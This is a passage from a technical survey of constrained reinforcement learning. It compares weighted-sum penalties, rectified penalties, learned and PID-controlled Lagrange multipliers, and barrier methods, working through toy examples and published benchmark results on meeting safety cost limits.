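The second derivative of this expression is negative inside the range for every w, so its minimum lies at one end. The value is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. For every weight below 1, the minimum is therefore at x = π/2, where the cost is 1, as if there were no limit. For every weight above 1, it is at x = 0, where the cost is zero and the loss is as large as it can be. When w is exactly 1, the two ends tie. Setting w to the optimal multiplier of 0.577 does not help, because the constrained solution is then the maximum of the expression.

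The failure comes from the shape of the trade-off frontier. If the reward is minus the loss, the frontier is R(c) = −√(1 − c²), which gets steeper as the cost grows, whereas the workshop's frontier flattens. The frontier therefore dips below the straight line between its two ends, and a weighted sum can select only the ends because every other point lies below that line. Ramirez and colleagues add that a developer cannot easily check for such a dip, since that requires knowing the frontier around the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

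A plain learned multiplier fails on this problem too. Even when λ has the right value, each gradient step moves x down one side of the arch, away from the solution. Depending on ε, x either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at one end. With PI updates, x reached the solution within 1,000 steps at all eight limits that Ramirez and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, and λ reached its optimal value. The proportional term acts like a quadratic penalty on the violation, and it turns the top of the arch into a local minimum if its gain exceeds 1/(1 − ε²)^1.5. That threshold is about 1.5 for ε = 0.5 and 4.6 for ε = 0.8, and they used a gain of 12.

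### What randomising changes

In the cosine problem x has to be a single number, but a reinforcement-learning agent can randomise. If it uses x = 0 on half its runs and x = π/2 on the other half, its average cost and average loss are both 0.5, whereas a single x with the same cost gives a loss of 0.866. Varying the probabilities gives every point on the straight line between the two ends, which removes the dip in the frontier.

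Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero in constrained Markov decision processes generally. For each λ, the Lagrangian has a maximum over policies. The lowest of these maxima is the dual value, and the duality gap is the amount by which it exceeds the best return that satisfies the constraint. If the policy cannot randomise, the cosine problem at ε = 0.5 has a gap of 0.366, because the dual value corresponds to a loss of 0.5, which only the coin toss achieves. When the gap is zero, optimising over the policy first or the multiplier first gives the same value.

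The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. It goes as follows:

1. The return is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the reward times the share of time, divided by 1 − γ. The cost has the same form, so both are linear in the occupation measure.
2. For any two policies and any proportions, some single policy has an occupation measure that mixes theirs in those proportions.
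3. The achievable pairs of return and cost therefore form a convex set, and the frontier never dips below a straight line between two of its points.
4. If the frontier is concave and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), the gap is zero.

The second step, replacing a mixture of policies with a single policy, takes more than averaging their action probabilities. Suppose a goal worth 1 lies beyond two junctions, and turning left at either junction ends the run. An agent that always turns right earns 1, and one that always turns left earns 0. Choosing one of these agents at random before each run, with equal probability, earns 0.5 on average. An agent that turns right half the time at each junction averages only 0.25. The single policy that matches the mixture turns right half the time at the first junction and always at the second, because only the always-right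 agent reaches the second junction. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses this kind of conversion to replace a collection of policies with one.

The theorem also requires bounded rewards and costs, and fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability can take any value in a range and the policy must handle the worst case. The gap is positive in this example and vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value.

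### What neural-network policies lose

The theorem assumes that the agent can choose any probability distribution over actions in every state. A network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that little is lost if the network can come close to all of them. Suppose that in every state it can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of u, and that B bounds the size of the reward and the cost at each step. With one limit, the dual value for network policies then falls short of the best permitted return of any policy by at most

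(1 + λ)·B·u/(1 − γ)

where λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With λ = 2, B = 1, u = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 3, and the largest possible return is 100.

They tested this on a grid where an agent could reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each value of λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took only a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly. When they made the agent treat neighbouring squares as the same state, the gap grew as the grouping became coarser, and with the coarsest groupings the agent could not learn a successful policy.

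Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in the literature do not satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A robot with such a policy can learn to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it cannot do each half the time, because the average of the two courses leads straight into the obstacle. The frontier can therefore dip again. The bound also applies to the best policy for each λ, and gradient training may stop at a worse one.

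### Why a zero gap is not enough

Suppose that an agent makes one choice per run. A bold action has reward 1 and cost 1, a cautious action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit is 0.25. If p is the probability of the bold action, the return and the cost are both p, so the best permitted policy has p = 0.25. The Lagrangian is

p − λ(p − 0.25) = (1 − λ)p + 0.25λ

The Lagrangian's maximum over p is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.25, the best permitted return. The duality gap is therefore zero and λ* = 1. But at λ = 1 the term in p vanishes, so all policies score the same, including one that is bold on every run. At λ = 0.99 the best policy is always bold and incurs four times the permitted cost, and at λ = 1.01 it is always cautious. A developer who knows λ* exactly therefore can't tell from it which policy to use. If training with w = 1 starts from p = 0.5, the gradient is zero and p stays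 at 0.5.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed multiplier, even the optimal one, can replace the constraint. The four researchers who wrote the zero-gap paper described a similar limit to their own result two years later. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), they prove that every constrained solution maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too. They also explain why such ties should be common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. Constrained problems often have only randomised solutions, and in those cases the deterministic policy ties with them without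 solving the constrained problem.

In their example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. A weighted sum gives 1 point per step at the base and w₁ or w₂ per step in the regions. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both weights are 1, every policy scores the same.

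The frontier of any problem with finitely many states and actions consists of straight segments. A weight selects a corner, or a whole segment if it equals that segment's slope. Most limits fall between corners. How much this matters depends on the distance between the corners. A large problem may have so many corners that some weight lands close to any limit. The two-action problem has only two corners, and they are as far apart as possible.

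Other fixed coefficients select the right mixture. A rectified penalty gives p − κ·max(0, p − 0.25), which peaks at p = 0.25 for every κ above 1. A log barrier gives p = 0.25 − μ. Even a weighted sum works if training adds a small bonus for randomness. With a bonus of 0.1 times the policy's entropy, a weight of 1.11 gives p = 0.25, while a weight of 1 gives 0.5 and 1.2 gives 0.12.

### Averaged and final policies

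If a learned multiplier λ is run on the two-action problem with a dual step size of 0.1, and the agent switches to its best policy after every update, each bold round raises λ by 0.075 and each cautious round lowers it by 0.025. Once λ is near 1, three cautious rounds follow each bold one. The average cost is then exactly 0.25, as it should be, but no individual policy has that cost, so the policy training ends on does not solve the constrained problem.

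Standard guarantees for these methods apply to the average of the policies produced during training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that using this average means storing every policy and drawing one at random, and that the limit then holds only on average over the draw. A developer who draws once and installs that policy on every robot has a one-in-four chance of a fleet that is always bold. Converting the stored policies into a single policy avoids the draw, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that this is hard with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour.

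Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that fixed weights also allow randomising between policies. A developer can train one policy with a weight of 0.99 and another with 1.01, then use the bold one on a quarter of the runs. When there is one limit and the duality gap is zero, two such policies are always enough. But the developer has to train both policies with weights close to the right one, and choose the proportions by measuring costs against the limit.

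The other remedy is to make the final policy converge, which smaller policy steps and damped multiplier updates do in the two-action problem. As λ settles at 1, the gradient on the policy shrinks, and p converges to 0.25 because the multiplier keeps changing until the violation is gone. The final policy depends on the path of training, so restarting with λ fixed at its final value would not reproduce it.

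Ding and colleagues prove convergence for two such methods. One adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier. The other uses optimistic updates, as Li and colleagues later did, and its error shrinks by a constant factor per step, though Lu and colleagues object that the rate depends on constants that may be unboundedly large. Lu and colleagues also use an entropy bonus, which makes the best policy for each λ unique. Their proof does not require the agent to have a chance of starting in every state, as many earlier ones did. If the algorithm makes K policy updates per multiplier update, the number needed for a target error δ grows, ignoring logarithms, as

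1/δ^(2 + 3/2^K)

The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2, and close to 2 for large K. On a constrained problem with two actions, a standard method kept oscillating, while the proposed method converged to the solution with no violation. The proofs cover policies written out as a table and a simple class based on fixed features, so they are encouraging for deep networks but not a guarantee.

### Feeding the multiplier to the policy

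Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They add λ to what the agent observes and train one policy on randomly chosen values of λ, so that it learns the best behaviour for each. The multiplier updates begin only in deployment, where the system measures the cost over a short period, adjusts λ and runs the policy with the new value.

In the two-action problem, the deployed agent would be bold once, cautious three times and then bold again. The multiplier records how far past costs have exceeded the limit. Jiang and colleagues also give the agent a record of its past cost, but theirs covers a single run. If some policy meets every limit with room to spare, costs and rewards are bounded, and the measurements are unbiased, the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. The average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best, where η is the step size and B bounds the violation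 in any step.

An agent with an ordinary learned multiplier could also keep updating λ after deployment, but it would have to relearn its policy whenever λ crossed a threshold. In the problem with two regions, such an agent switched about 8,000 rounds after λ had passed 1, which made its violations larger. The agent that observed λ switched at once. In a bigger test, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements. That test had no separate reward to maximise, so it shows only that the method can meet limits.

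State augmentation suits budgets that an agent can balance over time, such as time spent in a region, but is less suitable for collisions. The published algorithm starts with λ at zero, so the two-action agent would be bold on its first 14 runs, and the guarantee about the long-run average allows this. The system also has to measure its safety cost reliably for as long as it operates.

### Which methods the argument favours

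The answer depends on the shape of the frontier at the limit.

| Frontier at the limit | Weighted sum | Rectified penalty | Learned multiplier, final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattens (workshop) | reaches the solution at w = λ* | reaches it for κ ≥ λ* | reaches it with small enough steps |
| Straight (two actions) | ties at λ*, misses elsewhere | reaches it for κ > λ* | needs damping or an entropy bonus |
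| Steepens (cosine) | misses at every weight | needs a κ well above λ* | needs enough damping |

In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, the rectified penalty needs κ above 1.73, three times λ*, to make the constrained solution the global optimum. Even then, gradient training can fail. With κ = 2, it moves any starting point above about 63 degrees to 90 degrees, where the cost is 1. The guarantee for PI updates also holds only near the solution, so neither method is guaranteed to work from every starting point.

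Ramirez and colleagues are therefore right about the weighted sum, despite the zero-gap theorem. The theorem guarantees that the best weight gives the right value, but not that it gives the right policy, which is what a developer needs. The weighted sum is still sound where the frontier flattens smoothly. If the cost jumps across the limit as the weight changes, a developer has good reason to suspect that the frontier does not flatten smoothly. The argument gives no reason to prefer a learned multiplier to a rectified penalty, since both use the limit itself and can reach solutions that a weighted sum misses.

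## How each method responds to the choice of cost limit

Learned multipliers and rectified penalties train the policy to meet whatever limit the developer sets, even a wrong one. With a weighted sum, the developer instead chooses how much reward to subtract for each unit of harm. The choice between them depends partly on which number people can choose more reliably, and on how training responds when the limit is wrong or has to change.

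### Naming a limit or a price

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limit is easier to specify when it is a rate. One of their agents, of a kind that could control a video game character, had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. A designer can write these rates down directly. To test how hard it is to find penalties that produce them, they tried seven weights for each requirement. With the marker alone, every weight met the requirement and many gave good results. With the marker and the lava, only 2 of the 49 combinations met both requirements and performed well. With all three, none of the 343 did.

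Rates work here because each cost is 1 or 0 at every step, so its average is the share of time the agent spends misbehaving. Roy and colleagues admit that for other kinds of cost, intuition may not be enough to set a limit. They mention earlier researchers who first trained an unconstrained agent just to learn what range the costs fell in. (A limit on the average score from a harm classifier is similarly hard to interpret if the scores are poorly calibrated.)

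A limit stated clearly as a rate can still be a bad choice. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) describes a product manager who wants to improve one metric without letting another drop by "approximately X%", where X is often inaccurate and may be unachievable. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) warns that an arbitrarily low limit can produce policies that fail at their task. According to *Resilient Constrained Learning*, developers often can't tell how a requirement will affect performance until they solve the learning problem.

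Limits that are reasonable separately can also be difficult together. Roy and colleagues' agent could meet any one of five limits and still reach its goal. With all five at once, it met the limits but failed at the task. When Roy and colleagues added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, it learned to meet all six. A policy that met the five limits and reached the goal therefore existed, so an agent's failure at the task does not prove that the limits are too strict.

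λ* is the rate at which the best achievable return changes with the cost limit, so a small error in the limit changes the return most where the frontier is steep. A small error in the weight of a weighted sum changes the cost by about the error divided by the frontier's curvature, so the change is largest where the frontier is nearly straight.

### Frontiers in eight simulated tasks

The most thorough measurements of such frontiers come from the March 2026 revision of the study by Spoor and colleagues. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four, a point-like robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four, a running robot must obey a speed limit. They trained PPO on each task with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per weight. They then chose two cost limits per task, estimated the fixed weight that would meet each, and compared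 that weight with a plain learned multiplier and a PID-controlled one. The sweep took 2,000 training runs and the comparison another 480.

| Task | Looser limit | Fixed weight | Tighter limit | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 25 | 0.80 | 10 | 1.07 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 2.31 | 10 | 4.67 |
| PointButton | 25 | 4.33 | 10 | 7.95 |
| PointPush | 25 | 0.73 | 10 | 2.24 |
| Hopper | 400 | 0.07 | 25 | 1.11 |
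| Walker2d | 400 | 0.53 | 25 | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 0.79 | 25 | 1.70 |
| Ant | 400 | 0.61 | 25 | 1.28 |

These weights support the view that prices are hard to guess. The same limit of 25 corresponds to a weight of 0.73 on PointPush and 4.33 on PointButton, although the same robot performs both tasks. (Spoor and colleagues rebalance the reward and cost gradients, so the weights are not slopes in the original units.)

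The table also suggests how restrictive each limit is. On Hopper, the weight for a limit of 400 is only 0.07, slightly outside the range of the sweep, so that limit hardly restricts the robot. The weight for a limit of 25 is 16 times larger. On PointCircle, raising the weight by only a third is enough to meet a limit of 10 instead of 25, so a small error in the weight could cause a large error in the cost.

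A developer who can see a frontier like PointCircle's, which bends at a cost of about 20, can set the limit near the bend. But measuring the frontier took 250 runs per task, far more than most developers would do to choose a limit.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that each time the limit is tightened by the same amount, at least as much return is lost as the time before. This follows because the frontier is concave when policies can be randomised. A measured frontier need not have this shape, because it contains only the policies that a particular algorithm found. Spoor and colleagues repeated the PointCircle sweep on a smaller scale with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. The frontier had a different shape, and PPO achieved a better trade-off. The right penalty weight can therefore also depend on the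 training algorithm.

### Fixed and learned multipliers compared

No method was consistently best across the tasks and limits. On PointCircle with a limit of 25, the fixed weight finished at a cost of 4.75 and the PID multiplier at 23.37. The fixed weight gave the better policy, since it did about a fifth of the harm for a similar return. But it missed the limit by much more than PID did, and on another task it might have exceeded the limit.

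On PointGoal, all three methods finished above the same limit. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the fixed weight gave a return of −2,602 ± 6,697 at a limit of 25, while the plain multiplier gave 3,387. The large spread suggests that some fixed-weight runs failed disastrously, so even a weight chosen from a 250-run sweep was unreliable on Ant.

The first version of *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which covered only the four navigation tasks, was more favourable to learned multipliers. The plain multiplier matched the best fixed weight on PointCircle and PointGoal and earned more reward on PointButton and PointPush. Spoor and colleagues attributed this to the agent learning to earn reward first and then correcting its violations, whereas a fixed weight made it cautious from the start. The multiplier started at 0.001 in that version and at 1 in the revised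 comparison, which gives the agent less opportunity to learn to earn reward before it is penalised heavily for violations. This may explain part of the difference between the versions.

The first version also described the relationship between return and cost as almost linear, without the clear frontier that a trade-off should have. Its experiments did not rebalance the gradients. Its results for PID were already mixed. On PointPush, after first reaching the limit, the agent exceeded it in 20.8% of timesteps with the plain multiplier and 2.2% with PID. On PointButton, the agent exceeded the limit slightly more often with PID than with the plain multiplier, and on PointGoal the agent with PID never reached the limit.

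The revised study is good evidence that neither kind of multiplier is always better under PPO. It is weaker evidence of how well PID can do, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. They also did not test barriers or rectified penalties.

### When the limit changes

Suppose the workshop tightens its collision limit from 0.25 to 0.16. The best permitted return falls from 1 to 0.8, and λ* rises from 2 to 1/√0.16 = 2.5.

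Changing the cost limit has no effect on a weighted sum with w = 2. The robot keeps colliding on 25% of its runs until somebody raises the weight to 2.5.

A rectified penalty with κ = 5 moves the robot to 0.16 with no retuning, because κ is still above λ*. The same coefficient would keep the robot within any limit down to 0.04, where λ* reaches 5, but no lower. With κ = 2, which was just enough for the old limit, the robot would stay at 0.25. A developer who expects the limit to tighten therefore has a reason to choose a large coefficient, despite the problems it causes in training.

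A learned multiplier λ adapts to a new cost limit with a delay. In the control model of Stooke and colleagues, the limit appears only in the rule that updates λ, so a new limit can affect the policy only through λ. With a dual step size of 2 and full retraining after every update, the first update raises λ to 2.18 and lowers the collision rate to 0.21. After six updates, the rate is within 0.01 of the new limit.

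PI control reacts faster. With K_P = 4, the sudden violation of 0.09 adds another 0.36 to λ at the first update, taking it to 2.54. This addition shrinks with the violation. The derivative term does not respond to the new limit because it depends on changes in the cost.

Lowering the limit causes the most trouble for the log barrier. With t = 20, the robot had settled at 0.226, which is now outside the permitted region. The implied multiplier there is negative (about −0.76). The relaxed barrier with μ = 0.05 applies a weight of 20 instead and brings the robot back to 0.141, the solution for the new limit. With an ordinary barrier, the developer can lower the limit in stages, never by more than half the current margin, and retrain after each one. This takes nine stages in the workshop, but the robot never crosses the limit in force.

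Strict priority has no cost limit to change, so the robot stays parked. In the thresholded version, 0.16 becomes the new threshold, but an algorithm that enforces the threshold with a multiplier, as Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient method does, adapts with the same delay.

Loosening the limit causes fewer problems. If the limit rises to 0.36, the learned multiplier and the rectified penalty move the robot to 0.36, and the barrier moves it to 0.33 without letting it leave the permitted region. The weighted sum keeps the robot at 0.25, where it earns 1 when it could earn 1.2.

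### When no policy can meet the limit

In the earlier workshop example, forklifts hit even a parked robot on 30% of runs, and the limit is 0.25. If the robot's driving adds collisions as before, the best return at a total collision rate of c is 2√(c − 0.30).

| Method | Collision rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 2 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Rectified penalty, κ = 5 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Learned multiplier when λ reaches 10 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
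| Learned multiplier when λ reaches 100 | 0.3001 | 0.02 |
| Relaxed barrier, μ = 0.05 | 0.3025 | 0.10 |
| Thresholded lexicographic objective | 0.30 | 0 |

Every policy's cost is above the limit, so the table omits the ordinary log barrier, which needs a policy below it. For the same reason, the rectified penalty acts like a weighted sum with the same coefficient. The resulting compromise depends on that coefficient, which the developer probably chose only to be large enough.

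The learned multiplier λ grows without bound because the cost always exceeds the limit by at least 0.05. With a step size of 2, each update adds at least 0.1 to λ, so it reaches 10 within 100 updates and 100 within 1,000. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) makes the same argument for a method that learns a separate multiplier for each state.

In the table, a growing multiplier only brings the robot closer to the safest policy, but in a neural network it can also destroy what the agent has learned. Roy and colleagues trained an agent for 7.5 million steps with an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, then switched to a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. With an ordinary multiplier, the policy updates kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed.

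Their remedy is to make the weights on the reward and all the costs add up to 1. For a single cost this can be written as

λ = e^z / (e^a + e^z)

where z rises with the violation, a is a constant, and the reward gets the remaining weight of 1 − λ. Training stayed stable with this change. But the reward's weight still shrinks towards zero while the requirement remains impossible, so the change prevents instability without saving the task.

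Recovery can also be slow after the problem goes away, as with the strict limits that Peng and colleagues studied. If the workshop removes the forklifts when λ is 100, λ needs at least 196 updates to return to 2, because each update lowers it by at most 0.5. A cap on λ shortens the wait, but while λ is at the cap, the method is a weighted sum with the cap as its weight.

### Letting training relax the limit

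Calian and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared fixed multipliers, learned multipliers and their own method, MetaL, on four simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. They varied the limits and the difficulty so that only some settings had a solution. The score in the last column is the return minus 1,000 times the average excess over the limit. The highest possible return is 1,000, and all figures are averages across tasks and settings.

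| Method | Return | Excess over the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed weight 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |
| Learned multiplier | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

The learned multiplier did about as well as a fixed weight of 1. Heavier weights lost more than 250 points of return without reducing the excess over the limit. The best fixed weight, 0.1, beat the learned multiplier on the combined score, but it failed completely on the humanoid in a setting where the limit was attainable. The combined score is itself a rectified penalty with a coefficient of 1,000, so it favours methods that accept some violations in exchange for reward, which a developer with a legal limit would not want to do.

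MetaL adapts the multiplier's step size during training to reduce the critic's prediction error on a separate batch of data. In the pole task with an attainable limit, the step size grew while the agent was violating the limit and shrank once it complied. With an unattainable limit, the step size quickly fell towards zero, so λ stayed almost constant for the rest of training. This prevents the multiplier from growing without bound, but the final trade-off depends on when λ stops changing. Calian and colleagues intend the method for violations that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

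In Ding, Huan and Ribeiro's method, the developer sets a provisional limit and a penalty for relaxing it, such as αx² for raising it by x. Training then optimizes the policy and the relaxation together. The limit settles where the marginal penalty, 2αx, equals the multiplier. If the workshop's provisional limit is 0.15 and α is 10, the limit settles at 0.25, because the marginal penalty for raising it by 0.10 is 2 and λ* at that limit is also 2.

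The experiments used small problems with starting limits that no policy could satisfy. In one, a robot had to spend at least a set amount of time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third. A method with fixed limits neglected the third area, while the method that relaxes the limits divided the robot's time among all three. A larger penalty for relaxing the limits led to less relaxation, as intended.

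If the penalty for relaxing the limit is quadratic, however, this is the same problem as maximising the return minus α times the squared excess over the provisional limit, because the smallest relaxation needed is exactly the excess. The developer still has to choose α, a weight expressed in units of reward. It may be easier to choose than an ordinary penalty weight, since it matters only above the provisional limit, but the final collision rate again depends on a number that few people could name in advance.

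## How much tuning each method needs

An update rule adjusts a learned multiplier, so developers don't have to search for a fixed coefficient, but they still choose the rule's settings. The table lists what developers choose for each method in addition to the cost limit.

| Method | Settings | Effect of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | weight w | final cost far above or below the limit |
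| Rectified penalty | coefficient κ | cost above the limit if too small, unstable or slow training if too large |
| Plain multiplier | dual step size, starting value | slow approach to the limit, or oscillation |
| PID multiplier | three gains | oscillation, slow convergence or lost reward |
| Log barrier | strength t, safe starting policy | lost reward if t is too small, unstable training if too large |
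| Lexicographic objective | slack, often a dual step size | reward ignored if the slack is too small, extra harm if too large |

Implementations add more settings to tune. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has two settings for the plain multiplier and six for PID: three gains, two caps and a smoothing constant. Its version of P3O has four, because the penalty coefficient starts at 0.01 and rises or falls during training, with a maximum of 50.

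The number of settings is a poor guide to the tuning effort, since a setting with a reliable default takes no effort. But defaults for the dual step size do not transfer easily between programs. CRAX uses 3 for PPO-Lagrangian. For another Lagrangian algorithm, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) gives 0.0001 on one family of tasks and 0.00001 on another. Part of the difference comes from units and update frequency. CRAX measures the violation per step, so with 1,000-step episodes its 3 is equivalent to 0.003 per unit of episode cost. The other paper's algorithm updates the multiplier once per episode in the first family of tasks and at every gradient step in the second.

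### One run and one acceptable model

Ramirez and colleagues measured the overhead of a learned multiplier by training a small classifier five times with a fixed coefficient and five times with a multiplier. The median training time was 5.40 seconds with the fixed coefficient and 5.68 seconds with the multiplier, an increase of 5.2%. For a network constrained to switch off half its weights, the median rose from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes, or 1.6%. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs. These are supervised-learning tasks, so the timings don't include training the second critic that a multiplier requires in reinforcement learning.

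The number of runs matters much more. In the second task, the network recognises handwritten digits, and at most 50% of its weights may stay active. The fixed-penalty method adds a coefficient times the share of active weights to the training loss. Ramirez and colleagues searched for the coefficient by bisection. They trained at both ends of a range, then repeatedly at the midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) of the part that still contained the target, until the share of active weights was within one percentage point of 50%.

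| Run | Coefficient | Active weights | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

Seven runs take about 57 minutes at the median time above. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run.

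However, the requirement was only an upper limit, and the second run already met it with an accuracy of 99.97%. The accuracies in the table differ by at most 0.04 points, although Ramirez and colleagues argue that removing too many weights hurts performance. The coefficient they finally accept also leaves the network slightly above the limit. On a harder task, using the full allowance might be worth several more runs. A search that interpolated between the measured shares would probably have finished in about five runs.

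The workshop example also shows how much the number of runs depends on precision. Bisecting the weight between 0.1 and 10 takes nine runs to bring the collision rate within 0.01 of 0.25, but a developer who accepts any rate from 0.10 to 0.25 can stop after four. (The strength of a log barrier needs a similar search, as Liu and colleagues' own test showed.)

### Twenty coefficients and twenty step sizes

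The small classifier sorts 400 points into two equal classes, and its average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. Since only half the points belong to that class, meeting the requirement lowers accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty coefficients and as dual step sizes. The table gives five of them.

| Value | As coefficient: probability | Accuracy | As dual step size: probability | Accuracy |
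|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes hit the 70% target, with 84% accuracy. The other five, including zero, were too small for the multiplier to grow in time. None of the 20 coefficients hit the target. The closest, 2.15, overshot it and gave 74% accuracy. A developer who picked step sizes from this list at random would need about 1.3 runs on average to hit the target.

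Both methods got 20 runs, but a coarse grid is an inefficient way to search for a coefficient. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values of 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep may well find a working coefficient there. Bisection would probably find one in far fewer than 20 runs, as it did in the sparsity task. The accuracy gap is also between a model at the target and one that overshoots it, so a better coefficient might close the gap.

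The fixed penalty here was again a weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues did not test a rectified penalty, but if one is exact on this task, its coefficient only has to exceed 1.83, so the six largest values in the list would all work.

The task may also explain why so many step sizes worked. The classifier is linear and every update uses all 400 points, so there is no sampling noise for a large step size to amplify. In the workshop, with full retraining after each update, a small dual step size η needs roughly 12/η updates to bring the collision rate within 0.01 of the limit, or about 1,200 updates at η = 0.01. Above η = 8, the updates overshoot so far that the rate never settles, and at η = 10 it eventually alternates between about 0.11 and 0.39. All the failures in the classifier experiment came from step sizes that were too small, whereas reinforcement learning researchers more often report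 trouble with large ones.

### The 2022 benchmark

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, seem to contradict Ramirez and colleagues. Their benchmark has six tasks, from a four-legged robot with a speed limit to a car in traffic. They varied the dual step size in two methods: one with a single multiplier, and Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), in which a network sets a separate multiplier for each state. Larger values could make performance much worse, especially for FAC. They recommend keeping the dual step size far below the policy's learning rate, and used 0.00001 for the dual step size and 0.0003 for the learning rate. When they varied the penalty factor κ in their own method, the learning curves were almost identical once κ was large enough, and they used κ = 5 on all six tasks.

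Their penalty is

κ·max(0, Q_c(s, a) − δ)

where Q_c predicts the future safety cost of taking action a in state s, and δ is the limit, set to 0.1. This is a rectified penalty, applied in each state instead of to the average cost. The exact-penalty property predicts the flat response once κ exceeds the largest multiplier. Zhang and colleagues also tested a weighted sum, on a pole-balancing task, to illustrate how hard it can be to balance reward and safety with a fixed weight. The two studies therefore agree about weighted sums, the only penalties that Ramirez and colleagues criticise.

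The multipliers probably behaved so differently in the two studies because the benchmark's agents estimate future cost from samples, with a critic that is still learning. A large dual step size would turn errors in those estimates into swings in the multiplier. The form of the penalty does not explain the difference.

The κ sweep may also make the penalty look easier to tune than it is on its own, because Zhang and colleagues' method has a second stage that corrects each proposed action in up to 20 small steps. These corrections can hide differences between policies trained with different κ. The paper's results for the speed-limited robot include a version without this stage.

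| Method | Return | Steps that break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and correction | 966 | 0.63% |
| Penalty alone | 1,016 | 5.05% |
| Single multiplier | 897 | 27.17% |
| FAC | 979 | 1.07% |

With a small enough dual step size, FAC was safer than the penalty alone, and its reward was only slightly lower. Each method kept one setting across all six tasks, which is fair, but the penalty was part of Zhang and colleagues' proposed method.

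Later papers report the same sensitivity. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO as often unstable or poorly balanced because of this sensitivity. *CSPO* reports that changing the dual step size makes the cost oscillate more under PPO-Lagrangian than under its own method. The starting value also matters. At 0.1, even CSPO's method trained an overcautious policy that left part of its cost allowance unused. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls instability a broadly recognised challenge, even with a single multiplier. All three papers propose alternatives, so there was little reason to tune the plain multiplier carefully.

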